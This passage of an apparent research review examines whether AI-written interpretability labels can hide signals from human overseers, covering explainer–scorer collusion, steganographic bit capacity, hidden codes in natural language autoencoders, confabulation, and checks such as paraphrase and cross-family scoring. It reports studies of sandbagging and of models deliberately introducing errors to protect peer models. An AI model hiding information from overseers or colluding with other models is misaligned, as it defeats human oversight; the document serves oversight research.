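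The definition helps least when a label is true but omits what matters. Suppose a feature is active when a business email makes a promise the writer doesn't intend to keep. The label "business emails containing promises" is true, and it will score very well if the silent excerpts are random web pages, because hardly any of them are business emails. Both readers learn the same thing from the label, so there is no gap, but an overseer searching for deception will still miss the feature.

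If the explainer left out the deception deliberately, the label would be misleading by design but would still contain no hidden signal. Omission may well be easier than hidden signalling for an explainer trying to mislead an overseer, since it needs no help from the scorer. A test for hidden signals would miss the problem, but including honest business emails among the excerpts where the feature is inactive would expose it.

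### Reading a fall in the score

An easier way to look for a gap is to reword a label without changing its overt meaning, then score it again. If the scorer was relying on the overt meaning, the score should stay about the same.

Suppose two labels each have a simulation score of 0.80, and after a meaning-preserving rewrite one scores 0.75 and the other 0.10. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the same rewriting method lowers the scores of trusted labels, such as ones written by people who had no contact with the scorer. If trusted labels lose 0.05 on average, the first label's drop is normal. The second label lost 0.70, which is 0.65 more than expected, so its original score probably depended on something in the wording.

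If the trusted labels fall by 0.60 instead, the excess for the second label is only 0.10, and the likely cause is a rewriting method that damages every label. The spread of the trusted labels' losses matters as well as the average. A fall of 0.30 would be striking if none of 100 trusted labels had lost more than 0.10, but unremarkable if ten of them had lost at least 0.30.

This comparison is especially important for fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual fuzzing scores are very sensitive to wording, so a large drop in one score is weak evidence of a hidden signal.

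A small drop in a label's score after paraphrasing doesn't rule out a hidden signal either. Anwar and colleagues point out that some hidden messages survive paraphrasing. A signal that depended on a label's topic, for instance, would survive any rewrite that kept the topic. They also note that paraphrasing can remove legitimate content along with any signal.

### Short labels can still carry a signal

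A hidden signal needs very little space, so limiting the length of labels may not prevent one. The autoencoder examined in *DECODE* has 16,384 features. Since 16,384 = 2¹⁴, picking out one of them takes only 14 bits, the information in 14 coin tosses.

Ordinary wording involves many choices that don't affect the meaning. A choice between four equally natural phrasings can convey 2 bits, so seven such choices are enough to convey 14 bits. A sentence-long label could plausibly contain seven.

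Larger autoencoders need only slightly more bits, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of features. An autoencoder with 262,144 features needs 18 bits, and one with 34 million needs just over 25. Multiplying the number of features by about 2,000 adds only 11 bits.

These figures assume that the scorer already has a list matching numbers to features. Without one, the signal would have to indicate what the feature responds to. Choosing one of 1,000 common topics takes only about 10 bits, and the scorer can then use its own knowledge of the topic to predict which excerpts are active. The explainer can't send the test answers because it doesn't have access to the test excerpts. Sending those answers would take about 196 bits for a test with 100 active and 100 silent excerpts.

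The harm a signal does also depends little on its size. In Anwar and colleagues' measure, a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it changes an important decision. A strict length limit removes detail useful to human readers. For example, an explainer may have to shorten "stop after don't or won't" to "stop".

### When hidden signalling is collusion

Collusion is hidden signalling in which the explainer and scorer both act to keep the overseer from learning what a feature tracks. This definition is narrower than the usual one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of others, and adds that it may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to an AI system.

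*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI systems may learn to collude because it is profitable, whether or not their developers intended it. It also points out that many proposed methods for overseeing AI depend on models not cooperating with one another. Using one model to score another's labels is an example.

Hidden signalling can occur without collusion. Two copies of a model share the same associations, so both might link an odd phrase to the same kind of text. The scorer would then do better with the label than a person could, though neither copy had done anything to mislead an overseer.

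The pattern of gaps across features could help to distinguish collusion from shared associations. Shared associations should produce gaps for all kinds of features, including harmless ones, whereas collusion should produce them mainly for features that would concern an overseer, and the overt meanings of those features' labels should lead away from the concern. If the models are colluding, the gaps should also shrink when neither model has any indication that an overseer will read the labels.

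Even if the gaps were concentrated on harmful features, they could have an innocent explanation. Developers train many models to be careful about violent or sexual material, and such a model may describe it in vague terms whose usual meaning another copy of the model might know. To rule this out, researchers would need to include material that is unpleasant but of no interest to the overseer.

The same problem arises in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which classifies reported incidents of AI misbehaviour. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing a different goal or may have misunderstood the request. The classifier's instructions are to assume ordinary error when the evidence is unclear. This rule is sensible for counting cases of collusion, but an overseer shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust a label, because a label that misleads people is equally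 unreliable whatever the cause.

### Ability and disposition

In April 2025, Lermen and colleagues reported that language models instructed to cooperate wrote labels that an overseeing model accepted and that scored about as well as reference labels.

The deterrence argument implies that a high score rules out a deceptive label, and one demonstration to the contrary is enough to refute that claim. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about the millions of labels that researchers already use, because the explainers that wrote them were told to describe features accurately.

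*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. It compares research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which collapsed after one researcher found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment on sandbagging in which researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and it did. They object that the result would also be expected if models tend to follow instructions. The same objection applies to experiments that instruct models to cooperate on labels. A better test of whether models tend to signal would give the same explainer and scorer an ordinary labelling prompt and measure the gap. If the gap were no larger than for trusted labels, the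 test would show no sign of a tendency to signal under those conditions.

An explainer might show no hidden signalling, however, because it wasn't disposed to signal or because the particular features made signalling too hard. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that existing evaluations often confuse propensity with capability when situations vary in difficulty. Running the same features with an instruction to cooperate would help separate the two explanations. If the gap appeared only with the instruction, the models were able to signal but did not do so unasked.

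Researchers could also vary the strength of the instruction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimates its position from its responses. For labels, researchers could measure how much encouragement a model needs before a gap appears. A model that signals after a slight hint is more worrying than one that signals only under a direct order, even if both can signal equally well.

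A model's ability to send hidden signals matters even if it has no disposition to do so, because whoever controls the prompts can instruct it to. Training could also create the disposition if it rewards high scores and hidden signals raise them. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the evidence for scheming, but they accept that it is possible in principle and that poorly specified rewards often lead to unwanted behaviour.

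Some evidence suggests that newer models will act on behalf of other models without being instructed to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. After learning of their past interactions with another model, all eight sometimes acted against their assigned goals to protect it. Their methods included deliberately introducing errors into their answers. Rates of protective behaviour reached 99% with the more cooperative peers.

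Nobody told these models to protect a peer, which partly answers the complaint that such studies only show models following instructions. But the researchers designed the scenarios, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that contrived scenarios are weak evidence of how common a behaviour is elsewhere. The cause is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reports only tentative suggestions from the researchers, including patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents.

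The study makes uninstructed collusion more plausible than it was in 2025, especially in systems where models know about one another. It isn't evidence that collusion occurs in labelling, because an ordinary labelling prompt contains excerpts and a request to describe them, with no history of working with another model.

### Newer models and unrelated scorers

Greater capability should make it easier for models to signal covertly, but it also makes outside readers better at detecting signals. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, giving the outside reader more time to reason reduced the gap. Whether newer models make labels more or less trustworthy will depend partly on which models check the labels. A hidden signal is more likely to go undetected if the explainer and scorer are newer models than the outside reader.

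The interpretation of a suspicious label also depends on how capable the model that wrote it is. *Scheming in the wild* argues that, as models improve, incompetence becomes a less convincing explanation for some kinds of misbehaviour. A poor label from a small model is probably an ordinary error. Error is a less plausible explanation when a much stronger model writes a label that looks false to every human reader but still scores well on a carefully built test.

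Choosing a scorer from a different model family is a reasonable precaution because it removes the associations that two copies of a model share, but it gives only partial protection. Anwar and colleagues found that readers based on GPT-4.1 could partly decode the hidden content written by a specially trained version of GPT-4.1. Readers based on GPT-5 did less well, even though GPT-5 is newer. Shared tendencies within a family may explain this, though the researchers also suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could have interfered.

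Other signals cross between model families. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a model a secret desire to harm the user, told it to behave helpfully anyway, and collected its answers to everyday dilemmas. Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious, then tested whether a base model, one without the later training that produces an assistant, could distinguish the rest from the answers of a model with no secret. Amram calculated the probability the base model assigned to each answer after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and again after a neutral description, without asking it to classify anything.

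This method had an AUC of 0.94 when it combined evidence from 30 answers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). GPT-4.1 got 0.48 when asked directly which kind of assistant had written the answers. A base model from a different family did nearly as well as the one related to the writer. The models were small (about 7 billion parameters), and the work is a single-author preprint.

The result suggests that an unrelated scorer may be able to detect information hidden in labels, but it doesn't show that the scorer would use that information in practice. Scorers normally answer direct questions about one short label, and in Amram's experiment direct questions failed even with 30 answers as evidence. The calculation also required a description of the secret to test for. An auditor who suspected a particular secret could supply that description, so the method may be more useful for checking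 labels than for passing signals through them.

If a signal works on every model, replacing the scorer won't remove it, and using another model as the outside reader won't reveal it. If the tone of the loan summaries had been something all models detect and people overlook, the measurement would have come out the same. Anwar and colleagues suggest that when the aim is human oversight, the fixed standard should be human readers or models that approximate human comprehension. For feature labels, that means comparing the scorer with people, or with a model whose understanding of labels has been checked against people's.

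## What happens when an explainer and its reader are trained together

Most labelling pipelines prompt the explainer and the scorer but train neither, so the two have little chance to adapt to each other. A natural language autoencoder trains two language models together, and these do adapt to each other. One describes an activation in words, the other rebuilds the activation from the description, and both learn from how closely the result matches the original. Nobody asks either model to conceal anything, so any hidden signalling between them would have arisen from the training.

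Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic has used the method in audits of its own models.

### From activation to text and back

Researchers choose a target model and one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the software inserts the activation into the prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

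The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the chosen layer. It receives the verbalizer's text but not the original activation, h. A final linear step turns the reconstructor's activation on the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², with all activations scaled to length 1.

Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained:

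FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no help. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.80 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because it produces words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a lower reconstruction error, which makes it more likely to write similar descriptions.

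Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor started as plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text by guessing what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This initial training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Joint training also penalised the verbalizer for moving far from its initial way of writing.

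The readable English comes from the summaries and the penalty. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify an activation. Even a false description can identify an activation if the reconstructor has learned to match the two.

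The objective can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and its best guess is the average of the remaining possibilities, which is zero with or without the description. Its expected squared error is therefore 2 in both cases.

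A verbalizer trained this way could let a human reader down in three ways:

| Problem | Are the claims true? | Does the reconstructor rely on them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden code | Often false or meaningless | Yes |
| Confabulation | False | Not necessarily |
| Copying the input | True | Yes |

Confabulation means stating false details fluently. Copying means repeating the text that the target model was reading, so people learn only what they could have read for themselves.

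### Tests for hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested pairs trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 for codes by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French all caused small drops, which did not grow as training went on.

Two harsher rewrites lowered the FVE considerably, and the drop may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Because both remove information as well as change the wording, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count the drops as clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor.

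Some of the researchers' early runs without the initial training on summaries degenerated into garbled text, but the FVE still rose. The researchers think joint training would probably produce hidden codes eventually if pushed hard enough, though they have not seen this in runs that began with summaries.

Exact wording also mattered little in independent tests on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a model outside the pair reword descriptions without changing their claims. This did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation. The rewording model was also a Qwen model, so it may have kept some associations that an unrelated model would have lost.

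In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made a wider range of changes and measured reconstruction on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The original descriptions scored 0.84.

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

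We would expect this pattern if the reconstructor relies on the gist of the text. Shuffling individual words does much more damage than shuffling whole passages did in Anthropic's tests, but word order is part of ordinary meaning, so the loss doesn't point to a hidden code.

### Codes that survive paraphrase

Dingeto found hidden codes in a toy setting, in all five runs of the standard joint training. The target models were small networks trained on invented stories that followed a template, so the truth about each story was known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as being at a market with a mirror, but the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another word lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor was using the false word. It also used the false claim that Mia went on to paint, although the target model had not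 yet reached that part of the story.

To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. In the parts of the template that carried codes, the share of words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which suggests that the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading.

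Rewriting would probably not have exposed this kind of code. A faithful paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror. So Anthropic's results are good evidence against codes that depend on wording or arrangement, but much weaker evidence against codes made of false claims.

The toy setting may have made codes unusually likely. Each part of the template allowed between 8 and 20 words, so the pair had few honest ways to convey anything else about an activation. A verbalizer writing free text has more ways to describe an activation truthfully. Still, the result shows that standard training can produce a private code without any reward for secrecy.

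### A pair that started with false statements

In 2026, researchers repeated Anthropic's training on Qwen2.5-7B and tested how much the initial summaries matter, using the released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one pair and, for the other, statements that were related to the text but false, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

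| | Ordinary start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible here if it is true of the text the target model was reading, since nobody knows the full truth about the model's internal computation. By the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the pair with the false start were implausible, but its reconstructions were almost as good as the control's. Joint training reduced the control's share of plausible claims by nearly two-thirds.

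Training did remove some kinds of bad text. In another experiment, every initial summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." This sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to tell activations apart. False claims that vary with the activation can still help to distinguish them.

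The researchers suggest two explanations for the good reconstructions. The reconstructor may rely mostly on small true fragments. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. A pair that started with only the closing passages of ordinary summaries, which describe the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor learns to interpret. For instance, false statements about a weaving workshop might tend to mention other crafts.

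If the first explanation is right, the false claims are mostly confabulated details around something true. If the second is right, they may be a hidden code, because the reconstructor could learn things from them that a person would not.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen pair gives some support to the first explanation. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made the reconstruction noticeably worse when changed, so most of the details seem to have contributed little. But the audit was not very sensitive, detecting the topic only 28% of the time in a control where it was known to be present in the activation. Many small effects could also add up. And the released pair started with honest summaries, so its false claims may work differently from those of a pair trained on falsehoods.

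These results come from a small, fairly old model and a small set of documents, so they are weak evidence about larger systems. Claude Opus 4.8 alone judged the claims, on 1,000 texts. Larger models may do better. The same researchers estimated that 64% of the claims about themes from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 pair were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details, even though the pair's FVE was only 0.61.

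### Confabulation and the effect of training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common but that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which should in theory have pushed the rate down, but the differences were noisy. False claims related to the text also mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated ones. For example, a description that named the wrong king from the right dynasty would still help a reconstructor find the right region of activations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

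Lek and colleagues found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They trained new pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index. During training, this index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Plausible claims also fell in the other Qwen replication, which is consistent with this result. Anthropic, which found a flat rate, used larger models and a different judge, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

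In the four pairs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of claims. A guess about what comes next can count as unsupported even if the target model was representing that guess, so the figures may overstate the error. Some claims are clearly wrong, though. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

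The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In the singer's case, a reader would learn correctly that the text was about someone's real name, but would be misled if they believed the false surnames. The repeated "ell" in those surnames may have helped the reconstructor.

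Denamganaï tested how well the reconstructor could distinguish a true description from a nearly identical false one by comparing each description's reconstruction with the real activation. True descriptions gave closer reconstructions than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false description differed by only one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the true one gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to tell from the 50% expected by chance.

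This experiment treats the verbalizer's description as the true one. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of claims from the released Qwen pair lacked support, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, in which case a result near 50% would be unsurprising. The perfect score against other conversations is easier to interpret. It shows how well a description can identify an activation without being accurate in its details.

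A different reward may reduce the problem. Lek and colleagues trained the reconstructor to recover the activation from a noisy copy with the description's help. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" then becomes useful because it rules out a vertical activation that the noisy copy alone could not. Compared with standard training, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as informative as before, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

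### Copying the input

The target model computes each activation from the text it has read so far, so a description that repeated that text could in principle allow perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, and descriptions occasionally quoted whole sentences. Descriptions could not copy everything because they had to stay under 500 tokens and the activations came from longer texts. They warn that stronger optimisation could still lead to more copying.

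Dingeto gave the reconstructor the raw input in place of the description, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Dingeto concludes that the descriptions do much more than restate the input. But the input contains everything needed to compute the activation, so the low score may mostly reflect what the reconstructor was trained on. A reconstructor trained on raw inputs might score much higher.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It took verbalizers trained on four open models and applied them to versions of those models that had been fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Although the prompts contained none of the three words, the verbalizers' descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another version's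 word at no more than 2.8%.

All three versions of a model received the same input, so copying from it can't explain why the descriptions differed. The verbalizers must have got the word from the activations. But these models were trained to focus on a single word, and a verbalizer may be less successful with something that affects the activations less.

### What carries over to feature labels

The high rates of confabulation probably don't carry over to feature labels. A verbalizer's description contains many claims about a single activation, and training never tests whether the description would fit another activation equally well. A label usually contains only one or two claims, and the scorer tests them on texts where the feature is inactive as well as texts where it is active. A false detail, such as a document's date, can still go unnoticed when the scorer can't check it in a short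 excerpt.

Hidden codes of the kind Dingeto found also require a reader that can learn them. A fixed, prompted scorer can't learn that "mirror" means "compass". It can use only the associations it already has, including those it shares with the explainer. Selecting labels by score, or training the explainer on the scores, can exploit these associations but can't create new ones in the scorer.

Training the scorer as well would come closest to the toy experiment, where private codes appeared every time. The task would still differ, because predicting a feature's activity on new texts is harder than rebuilding one known activation.

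Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in either case. The pair that started with false statements wrote recognisable English and reconstructed activations well, but almost everything it wrote was false. A prompted explainer writes fluently because of its earlier training, whether or not its label is true. Šekrst and Geld add that a label can describe something that only occurs alongside what the feature tracks. Such a label can predict the feature's activity and then fail when the texts change.

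## Checks on what a label tells a human reader

A good score means that a language model can use a label. Researchers can check whether a person can use it too by changing the wording, the reader, the test texts or the feature itself. The results are easier to interpret when researchers run the same checks on trusted labels.

### Rewriting the label

Rewriting a label before scoring it tests whether the score depends on exact wording. A person or an unrelated model writes several versions, a second reader confirms that they keep the original meaning, and the scorer receives only the rewrites.

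A label passes if paraphrasing lowers its score no more than it lowers the scores of trusted labels. A pass makes a hidden signal in particular words or their order unlikely, but doesn't rule out one that survives paraphrasing. A larger fall may come from a hidden signal, or from the rewriter replacing a precise term with a vaguer one.

The check also assumes that the label has one clear meaning to preserve. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, report that over 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover Italian food, pizza ingredients or both, so two faithful rewrites might score differently. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features in a structured language instead of free English, which should make labels less ambiguous and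 leave fewer choices of wording that could carry a signal.

Scoring five rewrites of each of 100,000 labels adds about $2,900 at the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection. Having people confirm the meaning of every rewrite would cost far more.

### Changing the scorer

A scorer from an unrelated model family tests whether the score depends on associations that the explainer and scorer share. A lower score from the new scorer is weak evidence by itself, since that model may simply be worse at the task. Using two families in both roles gets around this problem. Suppose the average scores are:

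| | Scorer from family A | Scorer from family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from family A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Labels from family B | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Labels score 0.785 on average with a scorer from their own family and 0.745 with the other scorer, so sharing a family raises the average score by 0.04. Differences in general ability cancel out because each explainer and each scorer appears once in each average.

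If the advantage is close to zero, family-specific associations contribute little on average. A few labels could still depend on them, and the comparison can't reveal a signal that both families can read. A clear advantage means related models get something from the labels that unrelated ones don't, possibly just from a shared habit of phrasing. People should then look at the labels with the largest differences. The comparison takes two sets of labels and four scoring runs, while ordinary scoring takes one of each.

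### Features with a known meaning

Researchers seldom know what a feature tracks, so they usually can't mark its label right or wrong. They can still test whether a labelling procedure finds the right answer by using it on models built to have known workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such models: compiling a simple program into a model's weights, or training an ordinary model in a way that enforces a chosen explanation.

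A label can fail a check even when the explainer is good, because no explainer can name a model's true features if the autoencoder hasn't found them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a synthetic test with known features, in which three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Passing the test is reassuring about features similar to the known ones. But the known features tend to be simple, so a pass is weak evidence about a feature that tracks deception in a large model. Building the test models also takes expert time, though researchers can reuse them.

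Researchers can also use known features to measure how well the other checks work. If they attach false labels to 50 known features and a check catches 40, its detection rate is about 80% for errors of that kind.

### Asking people to predict

The most direct check is to give people the label and ask them to predict which texts activate the feature. This tests the assumption behind using scorers, which is that people learn the same thing from a label as the scorer does. If people predict about as well as the scorer, the label is informative to them, even if its wording also carries a hidden signal. If they do much worse, the label may be false, vague or too technical for them. Repeating the test with specialists can help rule out that it is too technical.

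Many human studies use an easier task, in which people see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of active inputs that match the description. Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits all three active pictures, so it has perfect recall, as "pet" does. The test shows that "animal" is too broad only if people also judge the other three pictures, which fit the description but do not activate the neuron. Paulo and colleagues also collected human ratings only for text on which the features were active, so these ratings are weak evidence that people and scorers agree about labels that are too broad.

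A fuller test can be very expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asking three people about every image in a standard test set would cost about $600 per description. Most of those images would be unrelated to the description, so the researchers selected images using both the neuron's activation and a cheap model's estimate of whether the description fitted. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. With 90 images and two raters, the cost fell to $0.72 per description. At that price, a million labels would still cost $720,000, and reading text probably takes longer than looking at pictures.

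The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one input in 1,000 contains the concept, raters with this error rate would wrongly mark about 130 inputs as matching and correctly mark one at most. The study reduced the effect of these errors by combining ratings with Bayes' rule, and it got the best results by starting from a vision model's guess. That starting point would be wrong for a check on hidden signalling, because it relies on the kind of reader whose judgement is in doubt.

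Starting from a neutral assumption avoids this, although it raises the expected error from about 12% to 16%.

### Writing texts that fit the label

Another check is to write texts that fit the label, run them through the model, and record whether the feature is active. This tests whether the label holds beyond the kind of examples the explainer saw. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat an explanation's success on data that was unavailable when it was written as a mark of a good explanation. That data can include cases sought out to refute the explanation. A person or an unrelated model should write the texts, since a model related to the explainer might share an interpretation of the label that human readers don't.

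Huang and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to audit OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. In their observational mode, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence, to test whether the neuron activated on them. A manual check found over 95% of these sentences valid. To find words that activated the neuron but didn't fit its label, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated it, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted.

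On average, only 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the label. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. These were among OpenAI's best-scoring labels, so its other labels were probably worse.

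The researchers point out that OpenAI's test included only five random texts per neuron. If a label wrongly covers a word that appears in one text in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the five texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

A failure on newly written texts can also be caused by the feature rather than its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten texts resembling each feature's active examples, without showing it a label. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. People who compared a sample of the failed texts with the real examples rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real examples, so poor writing doesn't explain the failures.

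One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can be inactive on algebra because a more specific feature is active instead. The study excluded most of the features it sampled, including rare ones, so the true share of unreliable features could be different. Testing a feature both on texts that resemble its examples and on texts that fit its label helps to locate a fault. If the feature is active on the first kind but not the second, the label is probably wrong.

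Each test needs one request to a language model and a short run of the target model, so it takes little effort unless people write the texts.

### Finding the odd one out

Intruder detection tests whether a feature's active examples have anything recognisable in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people or language models five short excerpts, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to pick out the one that did not, the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The human testers, who were the researchers themselves, averaged 65% over 56 features.

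People taking the intruder test don't see the label, so the result measures how coherent the feature is and can't show whether its label is accurate. If people find the intruder 90% of the time for a feature that is active on fraudulent emails, the result would be the same whether the label was "fraudulent emails" or "gardening advice". The test is still useful alongside human prediction, because if people can find the intruder but can't predict activity from the label, the feature makes sense to them but the label describes it poorly.

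The experiment also suggests how well unrelated models can stand in for people. Across features, the accuracies of the four larger models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, and with a person's at 0.77 to 0.84. The correlations with the person may be lower because the models detect shared patterns that people don't, but noise alone could also explain the gap, since the person saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts per feature and each model saw 100.

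### Changing the feature

A label such as "deception" suggests that the model uses the feature when it deceives, but none of the checks above can establish this. To test it, researchers change the feature's value and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Ablation sets the value to zero to test whether the behaviour depends on the feature. Steering tests whether raising the value is enough to produce the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate for an ablated one, and that steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature.

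In their second test, the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They chose groups of neurons by their labels and ran these tests on tasks such as converting units and naming capitals.

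On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Groups chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant words had much more effect, so the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, and they suggest that neurons may be the wrong unit to label.

Sparse autoencoder features can fail the same kind of test. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a published Gemma 2 2B feature that is more active on names the model doesn't know. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value within its natural range, at the name only, raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Swapping natural values between matched questions about known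 and unknown names transferred 12% of the usual difference in behaviour, and 5% for a related feature, neither clearly different from zero.

The method can detect larger effects. In a small model, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects transferred about 95% of the difference. The unknown-name feature distinguished unknown names from known ones, so its label may be a fair description of its inputs even though the model seems to make little use of the feature.

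A causal test needs several comparisons to be informative:

- **No edit.** Passing activations through the autoencoder already changes them a little, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures effects against a run that does only this.
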